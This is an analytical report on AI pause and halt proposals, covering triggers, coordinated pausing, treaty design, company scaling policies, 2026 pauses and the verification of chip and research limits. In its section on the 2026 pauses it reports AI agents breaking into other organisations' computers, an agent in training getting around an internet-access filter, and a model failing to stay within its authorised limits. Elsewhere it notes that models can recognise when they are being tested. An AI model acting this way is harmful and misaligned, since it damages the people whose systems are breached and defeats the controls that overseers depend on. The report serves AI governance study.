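| Compute limit | PauseAI; MIRI's draft agreement; *Keep the Future Human*; "Pause Button" paper; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers, cloud providers and inspectors | Before training ends, which usually leaves weeks | Mostly |
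| Incident | AI Kill Switch Act | The developer reports, and Homeland Security decides | Minutes or hours | No |
| Assessed risk | Conditional AI safety treaty; FRONTIER Act; the risk ceiling in *How to pace the US frontier*; *Superintelligence Strategy* | Auditors, officials or a rival's spies | Before the next stage of training or use | No |
| Political decision | MIRI's off switch; "hardwired pause"; the temporary pause in *How to pace the US frontier* | Nobody has to | Before the danger becomes irreversible | No |

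A compute limit requires the least judgement because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. The renewable licences in the "Pause Button" paper would let the chips enforce the limit. But experts disagree about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with limits from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They also cite researchers who think regulators may need to revise a limit every couple of months.

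Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they can't be run until a model exists. An incident is more persuasive than either but comes later. Expert assessors can consider everything relevant, including how well a company guards its models, but they may disagree even when they have the same evidence.

### Coordinated Pausing

Before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals, a group since renamed METR, test them for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals concluded that the versions it tested did not have them. Nobody had settled what developers should do if a later test went the other way. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but one company that paused alone would simply fall behind. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), therefore proposed that developers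 stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. A model "fails" if it shows a sufficiently dangerous one.
2. The developer of a failed model stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already on sale, and publishes no related research.
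3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer, preferably while a third party oversees the work.
5. Developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that started the pause.

The scheme needs to define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be for its developer to pause too, but Alaga and Schuett leave both definitions to later research. They want a high threshold for danger because pausing is so disruptive, but if it is too high, some dangerous models would not trigger a pause.

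They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Why developers would pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract between developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
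| Pausing requirements | An outside auditor | The law | A regulator |

Voluntary pausing would be the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Developers would publish test results only before releasing a model or related research, so the public might never hear about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor offers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

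#### Legal and practical obstacles

Competition law is the main legal obstacle. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust specialists, warn developers not to agree on prices or output in ways that would let them profit, and not to punish companies that do not take part. American courts may also refuse to excuse an anticompetitive agreement because it serves the public.

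These warnings are a problem for a scheme in which competitors agree to stop making and selling certain products. Each developer could reduce the legal risk by promising independently to pause, or by dealing only with an auditor. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries. An exemption seems safest for companies, but it would make a private scheme depend on government.

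Under contract law, courts often cannot force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could break the agreement and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties large enough, and tied closely enough to revenue, to make this unattractive.

Developers could also abuse the trigger. A leading company might exaggerate a danger to hold back its competitors, and one that was behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Others might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers would help, as would checking that the released model is the one the auditor examined.

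Finally, AI might advance suddenly when a pause ended. Researchers could spend the pause improving their methods on small models, then combine those improvements in the next large one. Alaga and Schuett conclude that a pause has to slow capabilities research as well as releases. But they are unsure whether developers should stop doing the related research or only stop publishing it, and stopping publication alone would not prevent a sudden advance.

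### The conditional AI safety treaty

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, crossing the compute threshold leads only to audits. A pause follows if an AI safety institute finds the risk unacceptable, but the wording is unclear about who has to prove what. The institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that the developer has to show the model is safe. But the duty to pause applies only if the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, so somebody has to show that the model is dangerous. Negotiators would have to choose between these standards. Because tests are often inconclusive, stopping every model whose safety was in doubt would cause far more pauses than requiring evidence of danger.

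A numerical limit might help. Scholefield and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator, which aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling of about 1% per company per month comes to

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

a year, more than a thousand times the nuclear figure. Engineers can estimate the reactor's risk from long experience with pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable data on superhuman AI.

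Another problem is that the most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only to models from its own country. An American institute would then judge American companies, and China would have to trust its findings. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, China had no official safety institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Each government would also have to enforce the pause against its own companies. The trigger is therefore less automatic than it looks, because a reluctant government could dispute the finding or delay acting on it.

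### Why MIRI leaves the decision open

Barnett and Scher would halt AI "if and when there is sufficient political will". They set no condition in advance, which is practical because governments that could not agree on a trigger might still agree to build the switch. A single condition would also not fit every level of the switch.

Barnett and Scher want research on when to use each level. Researchers could identify the most worrying capabilities, forecast when models will reach them, and look for points of no return. Governments could agree on international red lines. Barnett and Scher also ask which *warning shots*, alarming events that people survive, would persuade decision-makers. Examples include an AI system slowly gathering resources, causing a small disaster, or trying and failing to do something its developer had forbidden. Harmless demonstrations might also persuade them, so that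 the first convincing evidence does not come from a system nobody can control.

Barnett and Scher ask how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a real danger. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $D$ the harm a halt would prevent, and $F$ the cost of halting for nothing. Halting is better than carrying on when

$$pD > (1-p)F \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+D}.$$

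If $D$ is 99 times $F$, officials should halt whenever the probability that the danger is real is above 1%. At a probability of 1%, 99 out of 100 halts would be false alarms. Somebody who thinks $D$ and $F$ are equal would wait until the danger was more likely real than not. People who agree on the evidence can therefore still want to halt at very different times.

The formula also leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. Alaga and Schuett worry that people will stop listening if warnings repeatedly come to nothing. Someone who expects extinction has good reason to accept many false alarms, but the public may not tolerate more than one or two.

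An off switch takes time to work, so officials would have to act on a forecast to avoid using it too late. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, gives countries 120 days to register their chips. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, officials would have to start when it was at about half the dangerous level. The evidence would be weaker then, and the models would still look useful and fairly harmless.

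Leaving the decision to halt open lets leaders take account of dangers that nobody foresaw. It also lets them delay, since they can always find a reason to wait. A published trigger would not force them to act, but it would make any delay obvious and give companies and other countries some idea of what to expect.

### An unreleased model that can automate AI research

Suppose an American company trains a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the same amount as in the earlier comparison of treaties. An evaluation before release shows that the model can automate most AI research. The model has not harmed anyone or disobeyed any instructions.

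| Plan | Would its trigger fire? |
|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Earlier: the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would have prohibited the training run |
| PauseAI | Earlier, at $10^{25}$ FLOP, unless somebody could guarantee safety |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Earlier, at $10^{25}$ operations, if the new department had not yet written its rules |
| "Pause Button" paper | Earlier, if governments had chosen a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP |
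| ControlAI's regulator | Yes, at the latest when the model starts to improve other AI systems |
| *23 low-regret recommendations* | Yes, if the government had set its risk point at this level, but the result is an incentive to redirect research |
| *How to pace the US frontier* | The nine-month rule would keep the model out of AI research; the risk ceiling might stop more |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes, if the model is above the ceiling then in force |
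| *Coordinated Pausing* | Yes, if the evaluators count automating AI research as sufficiently dangerous |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Only if auditors find the risk unacceptable |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A rival might sabotage the company if its spies found out |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No, because the run is half the cap, though the model might have needed safety approval before training |
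| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because there has been no incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | No, unless the company chooses to act |
| MIRI's off switch | Only if governments decide to use it |
| "Hardwired pause" | Only if governments decide to begin it |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | No, since the letter sets no trigger |

The strict compute limits deal with this model earliest, but only because it is so large. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, developers could build an equally capable model within PauseAI's FLOP limit after

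$$\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 3} \approx 3.6\ \text{years}$$

and within MIRI's limit after about 5.7. PauseAI's exam-score test would probably still catch it. MIRI would have to rely on its research ban, or on lowering the limit in time.

The capability triggers are aimed at exactly this kind of model, but "most AI research" is a vague finding. Suppose that the model does a share $a$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research can then go at most

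$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as fast. At 51% the limit is about twice the normal speed, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Both count as "most". A shortage of chips for experiments would slow things down further. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much the model speeds up research, as well as how many tasks it can do. Barnett and Scher mention a fivefold speed-up, though only as a possible test of whether a model is too dangerous to spread.

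Several triggers also depend on somebody outside the company learning the result. The auditors proposed in the conditional treaty and in *How to pace the US frontier* would see it during development. Under voluntary pausing, the company could keep the model private and say nothing. Until governments put auditors in place, much depends on what the company has promised to do.

### Have companies kept to their own triggers?

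#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

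This is a halt trigger, at least on paper. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and one company reaching its threshold doesn't require others to stop. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Governments could have made the thresholds more consistent. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

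#### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

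The pledge always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, without the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had pushed for inside the company. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but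 accepts that the company was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and other companies may now weaken their own promises. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. Any company that decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold has the same conflict of interest.

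The threshold for automated research shows how hard that judgement can be. Until February, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, according to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this level, but said ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. A model that can automate most AI research would very probably have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic would then have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid its own rule.

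The new threshold is harder to reach. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If better methods and more compute normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the speed means multiplying it by $9^2 = 81$. A year in which it grew 50-fold would not qualify, since

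$$\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 9} \approx 1.8.$$

Anthropic also would not count a model that merely kept progress from slowing. The company had already clarified the definition in April, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

Since the model in the example automates only most research, it would cross the threshold only if progress doubled. Anthropic would then have to publish a risk report with an outside review and improve its security and monitoring. It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are containing the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic might rarely have the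 evidence needed for either promise to apply, because several companies are closely matched and secretive about their work.

#### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work that summer, mostly after their own AI agents broke into other people's computers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

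Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu reported. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes how Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies acted without waiting for a law or treaty, but they stopped only part of their work and then resumed it.

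A capability threshold also led OpenAI to restrict a model, but not to withhold it from the market. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began to release the model, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI did, however, shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed in a later test to stay reliably within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

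The broadest pause came in late September, when OpenAI stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which left the decision with OpenAI. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Competitors that had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did would have needed to know which account was right to work out which of their own models to stop.

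## Could a halt be verified, and how long will that stay possible?

Two rival governments that agreed on a halt would each want proof that the other had stopped, for as long as the halt lasted. Inspectors could already check large, declared data centres fairly well, but they would struggle to find small hidden ones and have even more trouble checking what researchers are working on. Better algorithms keep making small clusters more useful, so a halt that governments could verify today might be impossible to verify in a few years.

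### What inspectors can check now

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any chips somebody could use to break an agreement have to be under control. It divides verification into three tasks: preventing the misuse of registered chips, making sure that new chips get registered, and finding undeclared chips. It sorts the measures in eight earlier proposals by task, then examines how small a cluster could become before the measures stopped working. The earlier proposals mainly cover registered chips, with much less on new or hidden ones.

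Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent the misuse of registered chips in clusters of any size by watching each chip individually. The inspectors would use much the same methods as in MIRI's draft agreement and, if still in doubt, have the operator cut the power to the whole building. Much of the argument depends on that last resort, which works but is expensive.

New chips are also manageable for now, because few factories make them. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain, according to an estimate in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. A secret factory might become possible if much weaker chips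 were enough to break the rules, but it would still be easier to find than a data centre full of them.

Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project was more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could find 98.5% of all chips. Governments may well do better than Epoch because they have tax and customs records that it lacks, but nobody has publicly shown that they can reach 98.5%. About 100,000 of the missing chips, gathered in one place, would match the low end of William Fithian's estimate for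 the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra.

Investigators can also look for the data centres themselves. According to *Article V* of the draft treaty on the same book's website, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts and none below. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that resembles a supermarket's or a hospital's. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and paper mills also use a lot of power around the clock.

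Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most clusters of 10,000 H100s if the owners were not trying to hide them, and that smaller clusters would be much harder to detect. This is close to MIRI's guess. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters.

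How much a hidden cluster matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The table compares MIRI's limit with Aguirre's much higher one, assuming the chips run at half their top 8-bit speed.

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Would investigators find it, if nobody concealed it? | Time to reach MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach Aguirre's cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 3 hours | 4 months |
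| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Perhaps not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Probably not, without a tip-off | 4 months | 320 years |

Governments could therefore use satellites and sales records to police Aguirre's high cap reasonably well at present, but not MIRI's lower one. A high cap, however, would leave them less time to react if a country cheated. *AI Breakout Time* explains this with an idea from the nuclear deal with Iran. *Breakout time* is how long a country that abandons an agreement needs to reach what the agreement was meant to prevent. Each generation of AI helps its developers build the next, so progress speeds up as they approach a dangerous model, and breakout time is shorter under a higher cap.

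### Why research is harder to check than chips

Research on algorithms is hard to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a study of the new methods behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft agreement does not require people to register a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

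Larger experiments are easier to catch. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in big models, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want to try their ideas at scale. Reviewers might notice an unfamiliar method in code run at a monitored data centre, but they would never see code run at a large secret one. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban too.

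Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban. Eight concern secret projects and twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Five would establish what monitored chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some need no new technology. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best defence against secret projects, and governments already know how to reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter a great deal to an engineer reporting on an authoritarian government.

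At declared companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations to human inspectors, who would then rarely need to see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need some assurance that the system had read everything and that nobody had fooled it. Inspectors could also work at the companies full time, as nuclear inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another method is to keep testing the companies' models. If compute and research are both controlled, a large improvement in a model would suggest that somebody has broken the rules. But models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so a good or bad score could only justify a closer look.

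Other precedents are less encouraging. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The CIA and the NSA give their staff polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. The closest precedent for chips that run only approved models is copy protection for digital media, which people have been bypassing for decades.

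A ban could have a large effect even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because companies and investors would leave the field and most researchers would not risk prison. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments would enforce the ban.

It also assumes that people do the research. A secret project that relied on a capable AI model would have few employees who might reveal it. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could decently monitor people, but only the systems they knew about. Scher would therefore try to prevent models capable of doing AI research from being created. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score badly on tests of AI research.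 A bad score would not prove that the model was incapable of the research, because nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

Scher is still unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban. He also worries that governments could use some of these tools for political repression, which is a good reason to prefer whistleblowers and code reviews to software that watches everything a researcher does.

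### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Even if governments could verify a halt now, they might lose the ability before they wanted to use it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI assumes a regime much like the one in the organisation's draft agreement, with a compute threshold, monitored chips and limits on research. He identifies 15 developments that would make this regime impossible or far more expensive, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

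| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new ones | People learn to defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Usefulness of the compute threshold | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach to AI needs much less training compute | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
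| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases its weights; one starts to operate and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against cheats lose credibility |

Five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or software that people can copy, such as an efficient algorithm. Six more are difficult to reverse. The remaining four are mostly political. For example, a president who rejects inspections today could accept them next year. Barnett may underestimate how hard it would be to reverse the influence of AI companies, though. He grades it as reversible, but he also says it worsens society's dependence on AI, which he considers difficult to reverse.

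One pathway can also lead to another. Eight of them could lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett thinks restraint becomes much harder once that happens. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Inspectors would therefore have to check what even small clusters were running, possibly for as long as the agreement lasted.

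Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could do much of the work of building a dangerous successor, and models that somebody could modify to be dangerous. He allows inference on existing models because he judges that none of them meets this definition. But OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity suggests that developers are getting close to models whose use a halt would also have to restrict, although the rating is based on a different test.

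The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could only comply by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that officials had flagged. The commentary concludes that governments should give up on stopping AI and control its most dangerous uses, since nobody can verify how capable a frontier model is. But the case can also support Barnett's view that governments should act before anyone trains such a model, because it shows how awkward it is to restrain one that people already use. To verify a limit on training compute, inspectors would only need to count chips and operations, which is easier than measuring capability.

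#### What Barnett would do now

He recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments should find out where chips are and crack down on smuggling. New chips should have location tracking that nobody can turn off. Small buyers should mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, because chips spread across thousands of small offices would be hard to collect later. Countries that are unlikely to accept inspections should not get chipmaking equipment. Governments should also fund research on monitoring chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals about data centres and AI capabilities.

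Barnett thinks these measures would impose relatively small costs. That is true of reports and research grants, but less so of discouraging small buyers from owning chips, which would hurt universities and start-ups and make them more dependent on a few cloud companies. Governments could limit this harm by registering sales first and leaving restrictions on ownership for later.

Governments will not get a clear signal that time is running out. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a halt impossible to verify, or what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. This uncertainty could be used to justify almost any precaution, but several of his proposals would be useful even without a halt, because governments also want to stop chip smuggling and learn about dangerous models.

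### How long does a fixed limit last?

Algorithmic progress is probably the pathway that does most to determine how long a halt could last. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor $r$ of between 3 and 60. The unreleased model in the earlier example took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which is 500 times MIRI's ceiling. At the slow rate, an equally capable model would fit under the ceiling after about 5.7 years, as before. At the fast rate it would take only

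$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 60} \approx 1.5\ \text{years}.$$

The table adds a rate of 10 for comparison and shows the time until training the model would take only $10^{22}$ FLOP. MIRI's draft allows training runs of that size without permission, and a single H100 could complete one in about four months.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the model fits under $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time until it fits under $10^{22}$ FLOP |
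|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| Factor of 10 | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Factor of 60 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Governments that wanted to keep prohibiting such a model would have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improved. After three years at the slow rate, a limit of $10^{24}$ would have to come down to about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$, which inspectors might still be able to enforce. At the fast rate it would have to come down to

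$$\frac{10^{24}}{60^3} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP},$$

and one H100 can do that in about 80 minutes. No system for registering chips could enforce such a limit.

#### Why the estimates differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Aguirre's factor of 2.5 came from image recognition, and language models may have improved at a different rate. The compute an innovation saves can also depend heavily on the size of the training run, and Scher cites research which found this for several of the most important innovations. Two researchers who studied models of different sizes could therefore get different rates without either making a mistake.

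A developer also needs less compute to match a capability than to reach it first, because it can learn from published methods or train on the leading model's answers. An estimate of compute savings that includes these advantages will be higher than one that counts only better training algorithms. The higher estimate may be more relevant to a halt, because a developer that cheated would first have to repeat what others had already done.

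Neither number tells us how fast algorithms would improve *during* a halt. Both describe years in which companies were hiring researchers and buying chips as fast as they could. Suppose that progress slows in proportion to effort, so that the yearly factor is $r^s$ when effort falls to a share $s$ of its old level. If a research ban cut effort to 10%, the top of Scher's guess, the factor of 3 would become

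$$3^{0.1} \approx 1.12,$$

and the model would fit under MIRI's ceiling after about 57 years instead of 5.7. Even the factor of 60 would give 15 years. Progress might not slow that neatly, since a few exceptional people may account for a large share of it and AI systems could replace many of those who left. But the calculation shows how much a long halt depends on the research ban, the part of the agreement that is hardest to verify. Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

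#### More chips, less warning

Growth in compute can also weaken an agreement over time, by letting a country that breaks it catch up faster. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the United States and China both pause while China is six months behind. If China secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep buying chips during the pause, and their total compute doubles every six months. If China resumed work after two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months.

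The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, while doubling it would make any agreement unsustainable. Gan chose these values as an illustration, so month 19 is not a forecast. The example shows that cheap monitoring can be as important as accurate monitoring, and that a five-year pause like the one in *AI 2040* would need more favorable conditions than his basic example assumes.

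An agreement is also easier to sustain while one country has much less compute. If China had as much compute as the United States and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This favors reaching an agreement early, although China might prefer to wait until it could negotiate as an equal.

### Who thinks it is urgent?

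Three groups that want the ability to slow or stop AI appear to disagree about how much time is left. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues say international chip tracking "should begin soon" because it will only get harder. The AI Futures Project says Washington could make American companies pace their work today with almost no preparation. The academics who propose the hardwired pause think a pause could last ten years.

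| Group | What they have in mind | Who has to comply | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A halt that might last for decades | Every country | States may cheat with great skill, and small clusters will become dangerous |
| AI Futures Project | Pacing that gains about a year | American companies | Companies will mostly obey, and auditors can see what they do |
| Hardwired-pause academics | A pause of about ten years | The US, China and eventually others | Governments can retire nearly all training-capable chips, and efficiency improves slowly enough |

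The AI Futures Project's plan needs little preparation because everybody knows where the American companies are. Their employees can report violations, and the government can punish them severely. The project also doubts that companies would physically tamper with their own data centres, so it thinks auditors and software would be enough. A government breaking a treaty, however, could send engineers to alter the hardware or interfere with chips before they were installed.

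The AI Futures Project is much closer to MIRI on an international halt. It wants work on tamper-resistant monitoring to start now. The team is confident that governments should pace AI aggressively by the time AI can fully automate coding, and members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would begin aggressive pacing immediately and others are lukewarm about doing so, but all would start a moderate trial now.

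MIRI's urgency also comes from the growth in the number of chips. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would increase tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If investigators always lose track of 5% of it, the missing amount grows just as fast. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the problem from growing, so governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that chip production will not stay this concentrated indefinitely. This argument is the strongest part of MIRI's case because it holds even if dangerous AI is still a long way off.

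The hardwired-pause academics have less reason to worry about the growth in chips, because factories would stop making the ones that can train models. Their ten years depend more on algorithms. If the pause is to work, repeating the Astra training run should still take a fairly conspicuous cluster at the end. Suppose that means at least 1,000 chips, compared with 100,000 now. The compute needed could then fall by a factor of no more than

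$$100^{1/10} \approx 1.6$$

a year. Starting from a rate of 3, research effort would have to fall to about 42% of its present level ($\ln 1.6 / \ln 3$, before rounding 1.6). Starting from 60, it would have to fall to about 11%. A shortage of training chips might achieve the smaller reduction. The larger one would probably take a research ban as well, and at an unchanged rate of 60, a single chip could repeat the run in less than three years. The ten-year estimate is therefore reasonable for somebody who believes the low estimates of algorithmic progress, and very optimistic for somebody who believes the high ones.

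### Would Washington and Beijing let inspectors in?

MIRI's halt and the hardwired pause both need the United States and China to accept inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. They also leave out legal and political obstacles, which they say could matter sooner than the technical ones. Military data centres would probably be the hardest to inspect. A government with nothing to hide might still refuse to show them to a rival, and the rival could not know whether that government was breaking the rules.

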